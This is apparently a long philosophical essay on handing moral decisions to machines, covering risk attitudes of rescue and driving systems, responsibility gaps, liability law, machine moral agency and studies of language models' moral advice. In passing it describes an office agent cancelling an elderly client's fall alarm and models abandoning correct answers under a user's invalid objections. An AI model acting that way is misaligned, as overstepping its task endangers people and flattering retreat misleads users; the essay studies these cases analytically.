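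Her second example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up behind. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such moments, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

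Engineers usually program or train a machine to maximise the expected value of whatever goal they give it, which makes it risk neutral about that goal. Thoma argues that by following this seemingly technical convention, they tacitly treat the machine as a proxy for high-level agents. So a company that tells customers its car acts for them is probably wrong, at least about how the car handles risk.

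However, the case for risk neutrality depends on the odds. Over 100 rescues in the 34% version, always choosing Accident 2 would save fewer people about 46% of the time. Over 1,000 rescues, it would still do worse about a third of the time, and its advantage becomes practically certain only after roughly 100,000. A designer who expects a few hundred such cases is therefore in much the same position as the individual rescuer.

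The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and the probabilities are correct. Bad luck tends to even out over many cases, but an error in software does not, because every machine running it makes the same mistake. If the centres estimate a 50% chance of saving the three but the real chance is 30%, then 1,000 gambles save about 900 people, while the cautious policy would have saved 1,000. A designer who doubts her estimates therefore has a reason for caution that Thoma's examples leave out.

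The risk attitudes of users and designers may also matter less than the interests of the people waiting for help. Suppose someone knows that she will be one of the four victims but not which one. If the centre always chooses Accident 1, her chance of rescue is 1/4. If it always chooses Accident 2, her chance is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. However much she dislikes risk, the second policy is better for her, because the only possible outcomes are that she is saved or not, and this policy makes being saved more likely. This supports the high-level answer without adding up lives across cases. The argument is less convincing for people who can guess which victim they would be. Someone who lives alone in a remote place will nearly always be the single victim, so a policy of going to the larger accident gives her almost no chance.

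Thoma does not claim to have solved the Moral Proxy Problem. If machines act for their users, designers must knowingly accept policies that will almost certainly lead to more deaths. If machines act for designers and regulators instead, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make. A user may also have to live with the memory of her machine leaving behind someone it could have saved.

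### Releasing a machine that nobody can predict

When a machine learns, it is harder to say that people have decided everything in advance. AlphaGo's programmers could not anticipate all its moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go and improved by playing against itself, and a later program, MuZero, learned board games without being told the rules. These programs play far better than the people who built them, so their builders can't have chosen the moves beforehand. Similarly, a care robot that had learned from thousands of evenings might respond to a woman's refusal in a way that nobody at the company had considered or would approve of. It would be odd to say that the company had made that decision.

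The usual reply is that people can be responsible for releasing something they can't predict. A farmer who puts a bull in a field with a public footpath doesn't know whether it will charge anyone, but he is responsible if it does. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) take a similar view of software. They imagine an agent that acts according to a table. If the agent can't change the table, they hold its designer fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the agent can rewrite the whole table by learning and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

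This is a good reply about responsibility, but it gives up part of the original view. The farmer decided that walkers should run the risk of a charge, not that the bull should charge a particular walker. Similarly, a company that sells a learning robot decides to let a learning process settle how the robot treats refusals, and its customers decide to accept the results. That is still a moral decision and a policy, but it leaves much of the outcome open. So the claim that weak machines take over no moral decisions is true of a robot that follows fixed rules, but only partly true of one that learns.

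Designers can leave less open. The Andersons train their systems on dilemmas that ethicists agree about, and the system derives a principle it can cite to justify its actions. Ben Byford is less optimistic about machine learning in general. He says a system trained this way may be a black box that nobody can ask about its intentions, however good its designers' intentions were. Winfield would like an elderly person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. If the answers were reliable, she and her daughter would know what policy they had agreed to. Otherwise, the buyer of a learning machine has to find this out from experience.

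### The responsibility gap

A machine with only weak artificial morality can't be to blame for anything. If its behaviour also surprises everyone involved, it may seem that no human is to blame either. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. He argued that when such a weapon breaks the laws or ethics of war, nobody is responsible if three conditions hold:

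1. Nobody intentionally programmed it to break them.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that using it would have this result.
3. Nobody had control over it once the operation had started.

The office agent that cancelled an elderly client's fall alarm seems to meet all three. Nobody told it to put her in danger, foresaw that it would, or was watching when it did. If she falls and lies on the floor all night, her family can trace the cancellation to a manager who wanted a smaller phone bill and a company that sold an office assistant, but perhaps nobody did anything seriously wrong.

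Whether the second condition holds depends on how one describes the result. The manager couldn't have foreseen that the agent would cancel that particular line, but she could easily have foreseen that an agent with the power to cancel lines might cancel one that somebody needed. If she ought to have thought of this and didn't, she is to blame for taking the risk. A gap remains only when people took every reasonable precaution and the remaining risk was worth taking. Medicine has always had such cases, as when a patient dies from a rare reaction to a drug that her doctor was right to prescribe. Cases involving machines are more troubling because the harm can look as if somebody chose it.

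Sparrow would ban autonomous weapons because he thinks somebody should always be responsible when people die in war. Few people would ban care robots or self-driving cars for the same reason, so we need another answer for those machines.

One way to avoid a responsibility gap is to keep a person in control. Supporters of "meaningful human control" would let the machine handle the technical side of a task and leave the ethical side to a human. Fossa reports that this idea has been influential in discussions of weapons, surgical robots and self-driving cars. It prevents a gap when a human really does decide, but the gap may remain if the human's control is only nominal. An operator could formally accept responsibility by pressing a button before the machine starts, but it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible when the programmers did more to determine what happened. Susienka raised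 the same concern about human supervisors in 2026. The operator also cannot pass any of her responsibility to the machine if, as *The Start Button Problem* argued in 2025, a program does not accept responsibility.

Another answer is to share responsibility among everyone involved. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, whom Thoma quotes, write that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility". Thoma's work on risk makes this harder to accept. It seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they make cars cautious because their users would be, but if they make cars risk neutral, it seems unfair to blame a user for a gamble she would have refused. Each can fairly ask for a machine whose choices make sense from her own position, and no single design can satisfy both. But they can be responsible for different things, the designer for the policy and the user for choosing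 that machine and for how she used it. This division is harder to apply to the long chains of AI agents that *Intelligent AI Delegation* warned about in 2026, because the person at the top may not know whose policies she has adopted.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, also cited by Thoma, would hold all users of a type of car collectively responsible. If two people own the same type of car and use it in the same way, but a pedestrian stumbles into the road in front of only one of them and is killed, it seems unfair for bad luck to make that one answerable for the death. Users could share the cost through insurance. This is a better answer to who should pay than to who is to blame, since nobody thinks that paying a premium amounts to answering for a death.

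Fossa also mentions attempts to revise the concept of responsibility so that it no longer requires direct control. People already accept something like this in politics, where a minister may resign over a blunder that officials in her department made without her knowledge. The head of a company that makes care robots could take responsibility in the same way. But a minister knows when she takes the job that people will expect this of her, and companies would need an equally clear understanding before anything went wrong.

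### Constraining a machine or relying on its judgement

Liability law has to settle who pays for an injury even when nobody deserves blame. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that the right rule depends on how the designers meant to make the machine behave well. Designers can prevent it from doing certain things or rely on it to assess its own options.

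If a constrained machine does what it was supposed to be unable to do, that is evidence of a defect. A toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, however sophisticated its other functions are, and the ordinary rules of product liability apply. These rules also fit many machines that appear to reason about ethics. In this account, a machine that receives a table of possible outcomes and their values and calculates the best option is no more an explicit ethical agent than a calculator is. The same would be true of Thoma's rescue centre if it only multiplied probabilities by lives.

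The other kind of machine has to handle cases that its designers can't list. Most people would want a self-driving car to break a traffic rule if that greatly reduced the risk of a serious accident, but nobody can specify every situation in which it should. The maker therefore can't promise that the car will never do certain things, only that it will always take certain considerations into account. Harm caused by such a car doesn't by itself prove a defect. A court would need something closer to a standard of due care, and would ask whether the car's choice was reasonable, much as it would with a human driver.

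Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose two tests that rely on a machine's behaviour, because they think these systems are too complex and opaque for a court to have to look inside them. First, a theory of what counts as ethical in the situation must predict the machine's choices at least partly, and better than any rival theory. Second, the machine must not be guaranteed to always do what that theory calls ethical. A learning algorithm whose choices fit no ethical theory fails the first test, and a completely reliable machine fails the second. Neither test requires understanding or moral motives, so a machine with weak artificial morality could pass both.

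The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its machine causes even if nobody can show fault. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues fear that this would discourage companies from building machines that reason ethically. It might also make companies less open, since a company that has to pay regardless has little reason to let anyone examine how its machine works. These concerns are reasonable, but an injured person may prefer strict liability. Under a due-care standard, she would have to show that a machine she can't inspect made a poor choice. Under either standard, the money must come from people or companies. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that blame might fall on the company that supplied the ethical reasoning component, or on the machine itself as a legal stand-in for several stakeholders.

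They illustrate the choice with a robot floor cleaner in a house with stairs and a toddler. If the maker can't guarantee that the cleaner will never push a child down the stairs, it can label the machine as unable to reason about children and require an adult to supervise it. If the cleaner then pushes a child, the blame, if any, belongs to people, such as the developers or the parents. A more advanced cleaner would predict the consequences of its movements and generally avoid the child, though without a guarantee. It might well be safer than the simple one. But a parent who buys it so that she can leave the room, rather than stay and supervise as the simple cleaner's instructions require, must first decide how small the chance of a mistake has to be.

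## If machines had strong artificial morality

A parent who leaves her toddler with a babysitter also accepts some chance of a mistake. But the babysitter has agreed to look after him, can refuse a foolish instruction, and must explain herself if he gets hurt. A floor-cleaning robot does none of these things, but a machine with strong artificial morality might do them all, and buying one would then be more like hiring somebody than buying an appliance. The next question in testing claim 3 is how much this would change.

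### What a babysitter takes on

Delegation between people normally has four parts. When a parent hires a babysitter, the parent gives her authority to make decisions that would otherwise be the parent's, such as whether a cough needs a doctor. The babysitter accepts, and then owes it to the family to do the job properly. She keeps the power to refuse, either by turning the job down or by ignoring an instruction she thinks is wrong. Afterwards she is answerable for what she did, so she can give her reasons, apologise and take the blame.

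People already give machines authority in practice. An owner who gives a robot the door code and lets it phone the doctor has authorised it to act, regardless of what it understands. Strong morality would help the robot recognise the limits of that authority, just as a babysitter told to "do whatever it takes to get him to sleep" knows not to give the child whisky.

Whether the machine could accept the job is a harder question. *The Start Button Problem* objects that a program can neither accept nor refuse, but a machine that understood the job could agree to it. The babysitter's agreement matters, though, because she could have refused. If the manufacturer built the machine to agree to everything, the parent would learn very little from its agreement.

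The power to refuse protects the person in the delegate's care as well as the delegate. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a case from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues. A chief physician orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse knows the patient can do without the drug and refuses out of respect for his autonomy. A robot nurse with weak morality could also refuse, if its makers had programmed or trained it to. A robot with strong morality could refuse because it saw for itself that the order was wrong, even if its makers had never thought of such an order.

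The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus values soldiers' ability to refuse. *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes his example of a soldier who catches an enemy naked and finds that he can't shoot, though the laws of war allow it. Misselhorn replies that the freedom to act otherwise has no special value when someone has a strict duty to act. That seems right, and it means a machine able to refuse would sometimes refuse when it shouldn't. A parent would have to accept the same risk with a babysitter.

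Answerability has a forward-looking part, which is changing one's behaviour after criticism, and a backward-looking part, which is recognising that one did wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will make mistakes, so engineers should want them to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A machine might be able to change its behaviour in this way without an inner life. But a parent whose child has been hurt also wants the babysitter to see that she did something wrong. Punishment raises the same problem. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because confinement punishes only someone who values freedom. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, thinks that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it.

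### What the parent still answers for

Even if the machine had all four, the parent would still be responsible for choosing it, as she would be if she hired a babysitter who couldn't swim to watch her son by a pool. She would also be responsible for her instructions, for example if she forgot to mention his nut allergy, and for supervision, for example if she noticed bruises week after week and asked no questions. The babysitter may be at fault in all these cases too, but that doesn't reduce the parent's fault, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same injury.

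The parent is not responsible for wrongs she had no reason to expect. If a babysitter with excellent references loses her temper and shakes the boy, the babysitter is responsible. When a machine with only weak morality does something equally surprising, there may be nobody who is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. A machine with strong morality could fill that gap by being responsible for its own judgement.

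The machine's makers would still be in a different position from the babysitter's parents and teachers. They would have chosen its character, perhaps in detail, and sold thousands of copies. If all the copies were short-tempered, it would be hard to believe the company's claim that each had freely made its own mistake.

### May people make it do their moral work?

If a machine were a moral agent, its owner would have to ask whether she could also wrong it. Véliz assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count. Arvan similarly argues that machines with a human-like moral psychology would plausibly be conscious, with interests and wills of their own, and so entitled to rights and freedoms like those of humans.

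Arvan calls the resulting difficulty the New Control Problem. Besides the usual question of how to keep control of machines, people would have to ask how much control they and machines like these may fairly have over each other. Arvan thinks solving this problem would require at least what David Hume and John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make fair cooperation between people possible. He doubts they would hold between humans and machines with vastly greater abilities.

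Making moral decisions can also be a burden in itself. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) mentions the idea that a society exploits its soldiers if it imposes terrible moral choices on them without equipping them to make those choices. A triage program that feels nothing could relieve doctors of such a burden. But a program that could feel guilt might be distressed about the patient it ranked last. The hospital would then have moved the burden from a doctor, who can resign, to a machine that may not be able to.

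If its makers designed the machine to enjoy its work, it would have nothing to complain about. This may not remove the worry about making it serve people, because most people would be disturbed by parents who raised a child to want only to serve them. But the design does make it harder to say what the machine has lost, since the machine would never have existed without it.

All this assumes that a machine with strong morality would be owed something, which some philosophers dispute. Tollon argues that a being need not be a moral patient to be a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a machine could be a moral agent without feeling anything. Such a machine could not suffer from overwork. It might still have plans that its owner thwarts, but it is an open question whether that matters when nobody feels the loss. An owner could therefore have a delegate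 that is responsible for its decisions but is owed nothing. People have never met such a being, however, and may find it hard to hold one responsible while owing it nothing.

### Mind-less morality and moral zombies

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that moral agency doesn't require a mind, a view they called "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. They consider it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

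Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. An observer who looks at every line of a simple program may see only fixed rules, while one who sees only how the program behaves on a hospital ward may see an agent that learns, and may be unable to tell it from a nurse.

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of that act, and responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions or other mental states. A hospital could therefore identify its scheduling program as the source of a harm and shut it down without first deciding whether the program has a mind or whom to blame.

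This is a useful way to investigate an accident, but it doesn't show that machines have strong artificial morality. A machine may meet Floridi and Sanders's three conditions without having understanding or motives, or being able to account for its actions, and that is only weak artificial morality. *Levels of abstraction and morality* also finds difficulties with the conditions themselves. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone who deserves praise or blame. Hurricanes also cause harm, but nobody calls them agents. Floridi and Sanders can answer that hurricanes don't adapt their own rules, but adapting isn't enough to make something deserve blame.

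Véliz's own argument borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and sometimes betray its friends, all without feeling anything. She thinks that existing algorithms are partial versions of this creature, because they do some of the things that moral agents do. Her argument that neither is a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

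1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must understand why harm matters and care about it.
3. Nobody can understand or care about this without ever having felt pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies have never felt either.
5. Therefore, they are not moral agents.

She imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's aching arms would give a human passer-by a reason to help, but they only trigger an instruction in the robot, because it has no desires and no idea what an aching arm is like. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like.

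Semler's reply bears mainly on the third step. She says moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and argues that a machine could have each of these without consciousness. People don't feel anything when they believe that Switzerland is a country, so at least some beliefs need no experience. Pain is a harder case, but a being that had never felt it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is usually wrong, and how it changes what people do. If that being also wanted to do the right thing and helped a stranger for that reason, Semler would say it had acted for a moral reason.

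Semler is persuasive about concepts, since a surgeon who can't feel pain could still know when to give an anaesthetic. Motivation is more difficult, because it is unclear whether a being to which nothing has ever mattered could want to do the right thing, rather than just have a mechanism that makes it do so. Semler thinks the mechanism is enough, because desires are defined by their role in producing action and many are never felt. Someone who rejects that account of desire will agree with Véliz. Frank and Klincewicz describe a similar disagreement between internalists and externalists.

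Tollon raises a different objection, that nobody can observe other people's inner states either. If moral agency depended on them, people could never be sure that their neighbours were moral agents. Véliz can reply that neighbours have bodies and brains like one's own, which is good evidence that they feel things, and that there is no comparable evidence that software does.

Misselhorn takes a position between these. She accepts that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense if they recognise morally relevant facts as such and respond to them properly. But she denies that they are responsible for what they do, and thinks that agency without responsibility distinguishes AI systems. She also thinks that their status as moral agents depends on people, whereas a human alone on Earth would still be a moral agent. If a chatbot that helps users in a mental crisis went on running after the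 last human died, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen.

The disagreement is mostly about machines that don't exist yet. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that the AI systems of the time lacked the mental states needed for intentional action and had only minimal moral competence. She and Véliz therefore agree that those systems were not moral agents, but only Véliz thinks that a machine would need feelings to be one.

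### Acting for the right reasons

A machine might need strong morality for some tasks even if it always did what a good person would do. Purves and colleagues argue this about autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they were dissatisfied with earlier objections because these depended on shortcomings of particular weapons that engineers might one day correct.

The first of their two objections is that nobody can write morality down as a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't reproduce moral judgement. This objection is weaker against language models, which learn from examples instead of following a written list. Semler adds that if the trouble lies in how people program machines, it isn't a reason to think that a machine without consciousness must fail.

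The second objection from Purves and colleagues applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. Many people would think it wrong to send a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it because he hates their race, even though a decent soldier would have killed the same people. Purves and colleagues think people are also right to be uneasy about a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by killing human beings. They think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it doesn't act for moral reasons at all.

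*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects this argument, and the comparison has weak points. The worst thing about the racist seems to be his hatred, which a missile doesn't have. The sociopath is closer to the machine, but people may be uneasy about him because they doubt he will keep obeying the rules. Even if the weapon has only weak morality, the commander who sends it may still have good reasons for doing so.

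But the commander's reasons are general. He may have an excellent reason to defend a bridge but no view about the particular man the weapon shoots beside it. Susienka makes a similar complaint, that nobody bears the moral weight of the individual case. A machine with strong morality could answer this objection because it could consider the man and act for the right reasons itself.

Purves and colleagues allow that weapons which made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers might be worth using despite their objection. They also discuss an imaginary landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary landmine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without moral reasons, but it could still be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians.

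Another argument that machines need strong morality concerns reliability. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* holds that a machine that is both good and able to help with a wide range of tasks must make its own moral judgements. Véliz explains why with the example of a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering and tells it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add exceptions for vaccines and for later cases, but the machine is still following a stand-in for morality. In a similar example from Arvan, a machine that treats screaming and weeping as proof of wrongdoing tries to stop parents from sending a badly behaved child to his room.

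This shows that a general-purpose machine needs to handle cases its makers didn't list, but not that it must understand or care. If a system without feelings learned to tell vaccinations from assaults as reliably as a doctor does, it would have everything this argument requires. Of the two arguments, then, only the argument from right reasons requires strong morality, and it matters most to people who think the reasons for a decision count as well as its results.

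### What tests of language models can show

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, and fluent, careful prose can make bad advice seem good. Still, the result is evidence that ordinary readers can't tell from the quality of an answer whether a moral agent wrote it.

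Other researchers have used tests designed for people. Semler discusses a 2023 experiment at Microsoft in which GPT-4 scored at about the level of graduate students on the Defining Issues Test. The test presents a dilemma and a list of considerations, and measures people's moral development by which considerations they choose as most important. The dilemmas in the experiment were new but had a familiar structure. Semler points out that the test is based on a famous theory, so the model's training data probably included many examples of the reasoning that earns a high score.

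Consistency is a more demanding test of artificial morality. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, when a moral rule conflicted with producing the best result.

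A second study, with 474 people, found this bias again. It also found that most of the models, unlike the human participants, were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. For example, a model might answer no when a man asks whether he should tell his sister that her husband is cheating on her, and no again when he asks whether he should keep it from her. It would then have advised him both to stay silent and to speak. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

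Someone responding to the moral reasons shouldn't change her mind when the question is reversed, because the husband's affair and the sister's interests are the same in both versions. But inconsistency doesn't prove that a being isn't a moral agent. Human judgements also shift with irrelevant wording, and the people in these studies showed some omission bias.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The biases probably come from that training. If so, a company can change how its model advises millions of people on moral questions without meaning to or noticing.

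In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it, and call for tests meant to detect this. A tester might change a detail that matters, such as whether a patient agreed to a treatment, and then one that doesn't, such as the patient's name. A competent model's answer should respond only to the first change.

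Semler illustrates the same distinction with a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because he knows the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing and may even say the joke is wrong, but his reason isn't moral. She thinks chatbots trained on human ratings are always in his position, since the training rewards answers that people rate highly. She also cites experiments in which models gave up correct answers when a user made invalid objections, which suggests that the answers didn't really depend on the reasons the models had offered.

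Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their failures are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Her point about training is less likely to become outdated, but the same reasoning might wrongly rule out human morality. Children also learn morality partly through praise and scolding, and many later come to care about other people for their own sake. Semler replies that children develop the ability to reflect on moral principles, while systems trained by pattern recognition and ratings don't seem able to acquire it. Researchers would have to find out whether newer systems can.

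Even a perfect score on a competence test wouldn't show that a model's morality was strong unless people first agreed about what strong morality requires. Floridi and Sanders would allow a system to qualify as a moral agent without taking the test. Semler would treat passing as important evidence, but would also require the system to have real beliefs and desires. Véliz would accept no behavioural test as enough, since a moral zombie would pass every one. A hospital can learn a lot from such tests about how a model will treat its patients, but it can't learn from them alone whether the model is a moral agent or only a tool.

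### Does the contrast depend on the machine?

People who think the contrast between moral and ordinary tasks depends on the machine could mean one of two opposite things. A third view denies claim 3 altogether.

An insurer that installs a program to refuse claims affects its patients' lives, even if *The Start Button Problem* is right that people only activate such machines rather than delegate to them. This is a problem for the first view, that delegation raises moral questions only if the machine is a real agent that can accept the task.

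Delegating a moral decision to a machine would still be the delegator's own moral decision if the machine were a moral agent. Choosing a babysitter is a moral decision even though the babysitter is a full moral agent. She is responsible for her own conduct, which was never the parent's responsibility, but the parent is still responsible for choosing her. The second possibility, that the decision would belong only to the machine if it were an agent, is therefore wrong.

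On the third view, everything depends on what is being decided and nothing on the machine. To test it, one can hold the task fixed and change the machine, then hold the machine fixed and change the task:

| | Ordinary task: tidying a novelist's own drafts | Moral task: deciding when to call for help |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak morality** | Not a moral decision, because only the novelist can lose by it | A moral decision. Only people can answer for it |
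| **Strong morality** | A moral decision if the machine has claims of its own, and otherwise not | A moral decision. The owner answers for choosing, instructing and supervising, and the machine for its own judgement. Any claims it has also count |

In both cells on the right, the choice is a moral decision, so changing the machine makes no difference to that. It does affect who can answer for the decision afterwards and which objections apply. For example, Purves and colleagues' objection about reasons applies to a weak machine but might not apply to a strong one. Semler argues in her thesis that delegating moral decisions to existing AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. If she is right, the machine's nature helps determine whether the delegator chooses well. But choosing badly in this way is a moral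 failing, so her argument depends on the choice being a moral one.

The machine can matter in the left-hand column. If it has interests or claims, telling it to spend the night on the novelist's drafts affects someone besides her, so the task is no longer purely her own business. The third view therefore needs a small correction to count the machine among those the choice may affect. This does not support Claim 3, because strong morality would narrow the contrast it was supposed to explain. Even having a machine sort holiday photographs could become a moral matter if the machine might reasonably object.

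For now, the novelist may not know which row of the table applies to her. She may wrong a machine by treating it as a tool when it is a worker. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may blame the machine for something its makers did, and Véliz fears that companies would gladly let her.

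## Which moral decisions may be handed over

Suppose a hospital has enough of a new drug to treat 20 people this month, and 50 need it. Some of those who go without will die. A company offers the hospital a program that ranks the patients using their records. Buying it is a moral decision whether or not the program is a moral agent. Some philosophers would say the hospital should never let a machine choose between patients. Others would first ask how much time the staff have and what the program can do. Another argument is that the hospital has a duty to follow the program if it ranks patients better than the staff do.

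### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents and find none of them good enough. One reason is that such machines are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where moral questions come up. They reply that if every machine that could harm a person had to reason about morality, even toasters would have to, since they can burn people.

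Another reason given for building machines with moral reasoning is that it would stop them from hurting people. An automatic lift door can crush a passenger, but a sensor can prevent this without any moral reasoning. Some machine ethicists also hope that a machine with morals would refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking could stop a woman who has had a few drinks at home from escaping a violent partner. They are also unconvinced that machines would make better moral judgements than people. That claim assumes that there are objective moral truths for a machine to get right, and that emotions only get in the way.

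"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" concludes that engineers should build safe machines and leave moral roles to people, and that companies should not sell artificial moral agents for now. The argument is mostly about the burden of proof. The lack of a good reason to build something doesn't show that building it would be wrong, and a hospital that found a good reason could go ahead while accepting everything the paper says about toasters and lifts.

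Misselhorn is more definite about what to exclude, but she also permits more. She ends her review of the debate with three guidelines, the first of which is that "moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it". A care robot that acted as its owner's moral proxy could meet this condition if the owner had agreed to have it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would not give a robot that role.

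Her second guideline is the strictest: "Artificial systems should not make decisions about life and death of humans." It rules out autonomous weapons and makes her wary of self-driving cars. Engineers might have to specify in advance whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, and hitting that person would then be intentional. The third guideline requires that "humans always take responsibility in a substantial sense", so nominal control is not enough.

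Misselhorn also warns that designers can hide a moral decision inside a technical setting. A car that puts its passengers' safety first moves the risk onto pedestrians, even if nobody involved mentions ethics. The hospital's program might rank patients by how many years of life the drug would probably give them. This medical-sounding measure puts most old people at the bottom of the list.

The second guideline is easiest to accept for weapons, because an army can always decline to fire. The hospital has to choose which 20 of its 50 patients get the drug. The other 30 will go without it whoever draws up the list, so excluding the program does not by itself save any of them. It may still matter to the patients that a person decided, as Susienka argues. But then the case for the guideline rests on the patients' claim to a human judgement, and someone has to weigh that claim against any lives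 the program would save.

### Making a chair and giving to the poor

In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) think that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right for deeper reasons than they give. They rely on Aristotle's distinction between production and action. Production aims at a separate object, such as a chair, which can be equally good whether a carpenter or a machine made it. The point of an action such as giving to the poor lies partly in the person who does it. Someone who gives out of generosity becomes more generous, while a politician who gives the same sum for the cameras does not.

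On this view, a moral action must be voluntary, which means that the agent wills it herself and knows what she is doing and why. It is good only if the act, the intention and the circumstances are all good. Machines get their goals from people and choose only the means, so Sison and Redín conclude that machines can produce things but cannot act. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that even if a car behaved just as a virtuous driver would, its behaviour might reveal nothing about why it behaved that way.

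A woman might set up a program to send part of her salary to whichever charities need it most. The program can make payments for thirty years, and they may do a great deal of good, but any generosity is hers. If she set it up to impress her colleagues and then forgot about it, the payments never involved any generosity.

This argument shows that certain things cannot be handed over, but it does not rule out using the program. The program can produce a list, and the people who use the list then act well or badly. Sison and Redín seem to accept this, since they regard most uses of machines as matters for practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right in particular circumstances, rather than for absolute bans. By their argument, though, if the hospital staff adopt the list without asking what it is meant to achieve, none of them is treating the patients justly, even if the right patients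 get the drug.

The patients might reasonably care more about getting the drug. A list is a product, and the staff's good intentions don't help a patient whom it wrongly leaves out. The argument about machines also has a weak step. Sison and Redín say that a machine can't depart from its algorithm, but people can't depart from the laws of nature that govern their brains, and nobody infers from this alone that people never act. Sison and Redín answer that living things have an inner source of movement, which Aristotle called the soul, but they admit that nobody can verify this by observation.

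### Which machines, and for what

Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* weighs nine reasons against building artificial moral agents and seven in favour, focusing mainly on what Moor called explicit ethical agents. It concludes that people should keep developing such machines, but should not make every machine a moral agent or outsource every moral decision. Formosa and Ryan think most of the objections are reasons for caution in particular settings. For example, young children may form unhealthy attachments to robots that look after them, but that is no reason to keep a robot assistant out of an office.

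Their most important disagreement with van Wynsberghe and Robbins is about whether safe machines are enough. Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which they are not:

- **Doing nothing allows harm.** A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- **One person's safety conflicts with another's.** A car may be able to avoid one pedestrian only by hitting another.
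- **Safety conflicts with something else that matters.** A robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take her medicine even after she had made a considered decision to refuse it.

They add a second requirement, that a machine should make the decision only if passing it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. This requirement matters a great deal because moral conflicts are very common and people can handle many of them.

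Sison and Redín reply that a safety rule could prohibit people from standing between the robot and the river, and that somebody could build another robot for rescues. The other two situations arise only if people put machines in them, and a law could forbid that. They also ask what anyone gains by giving moral decisions to something quick and efficient that can't take responsibility for them.

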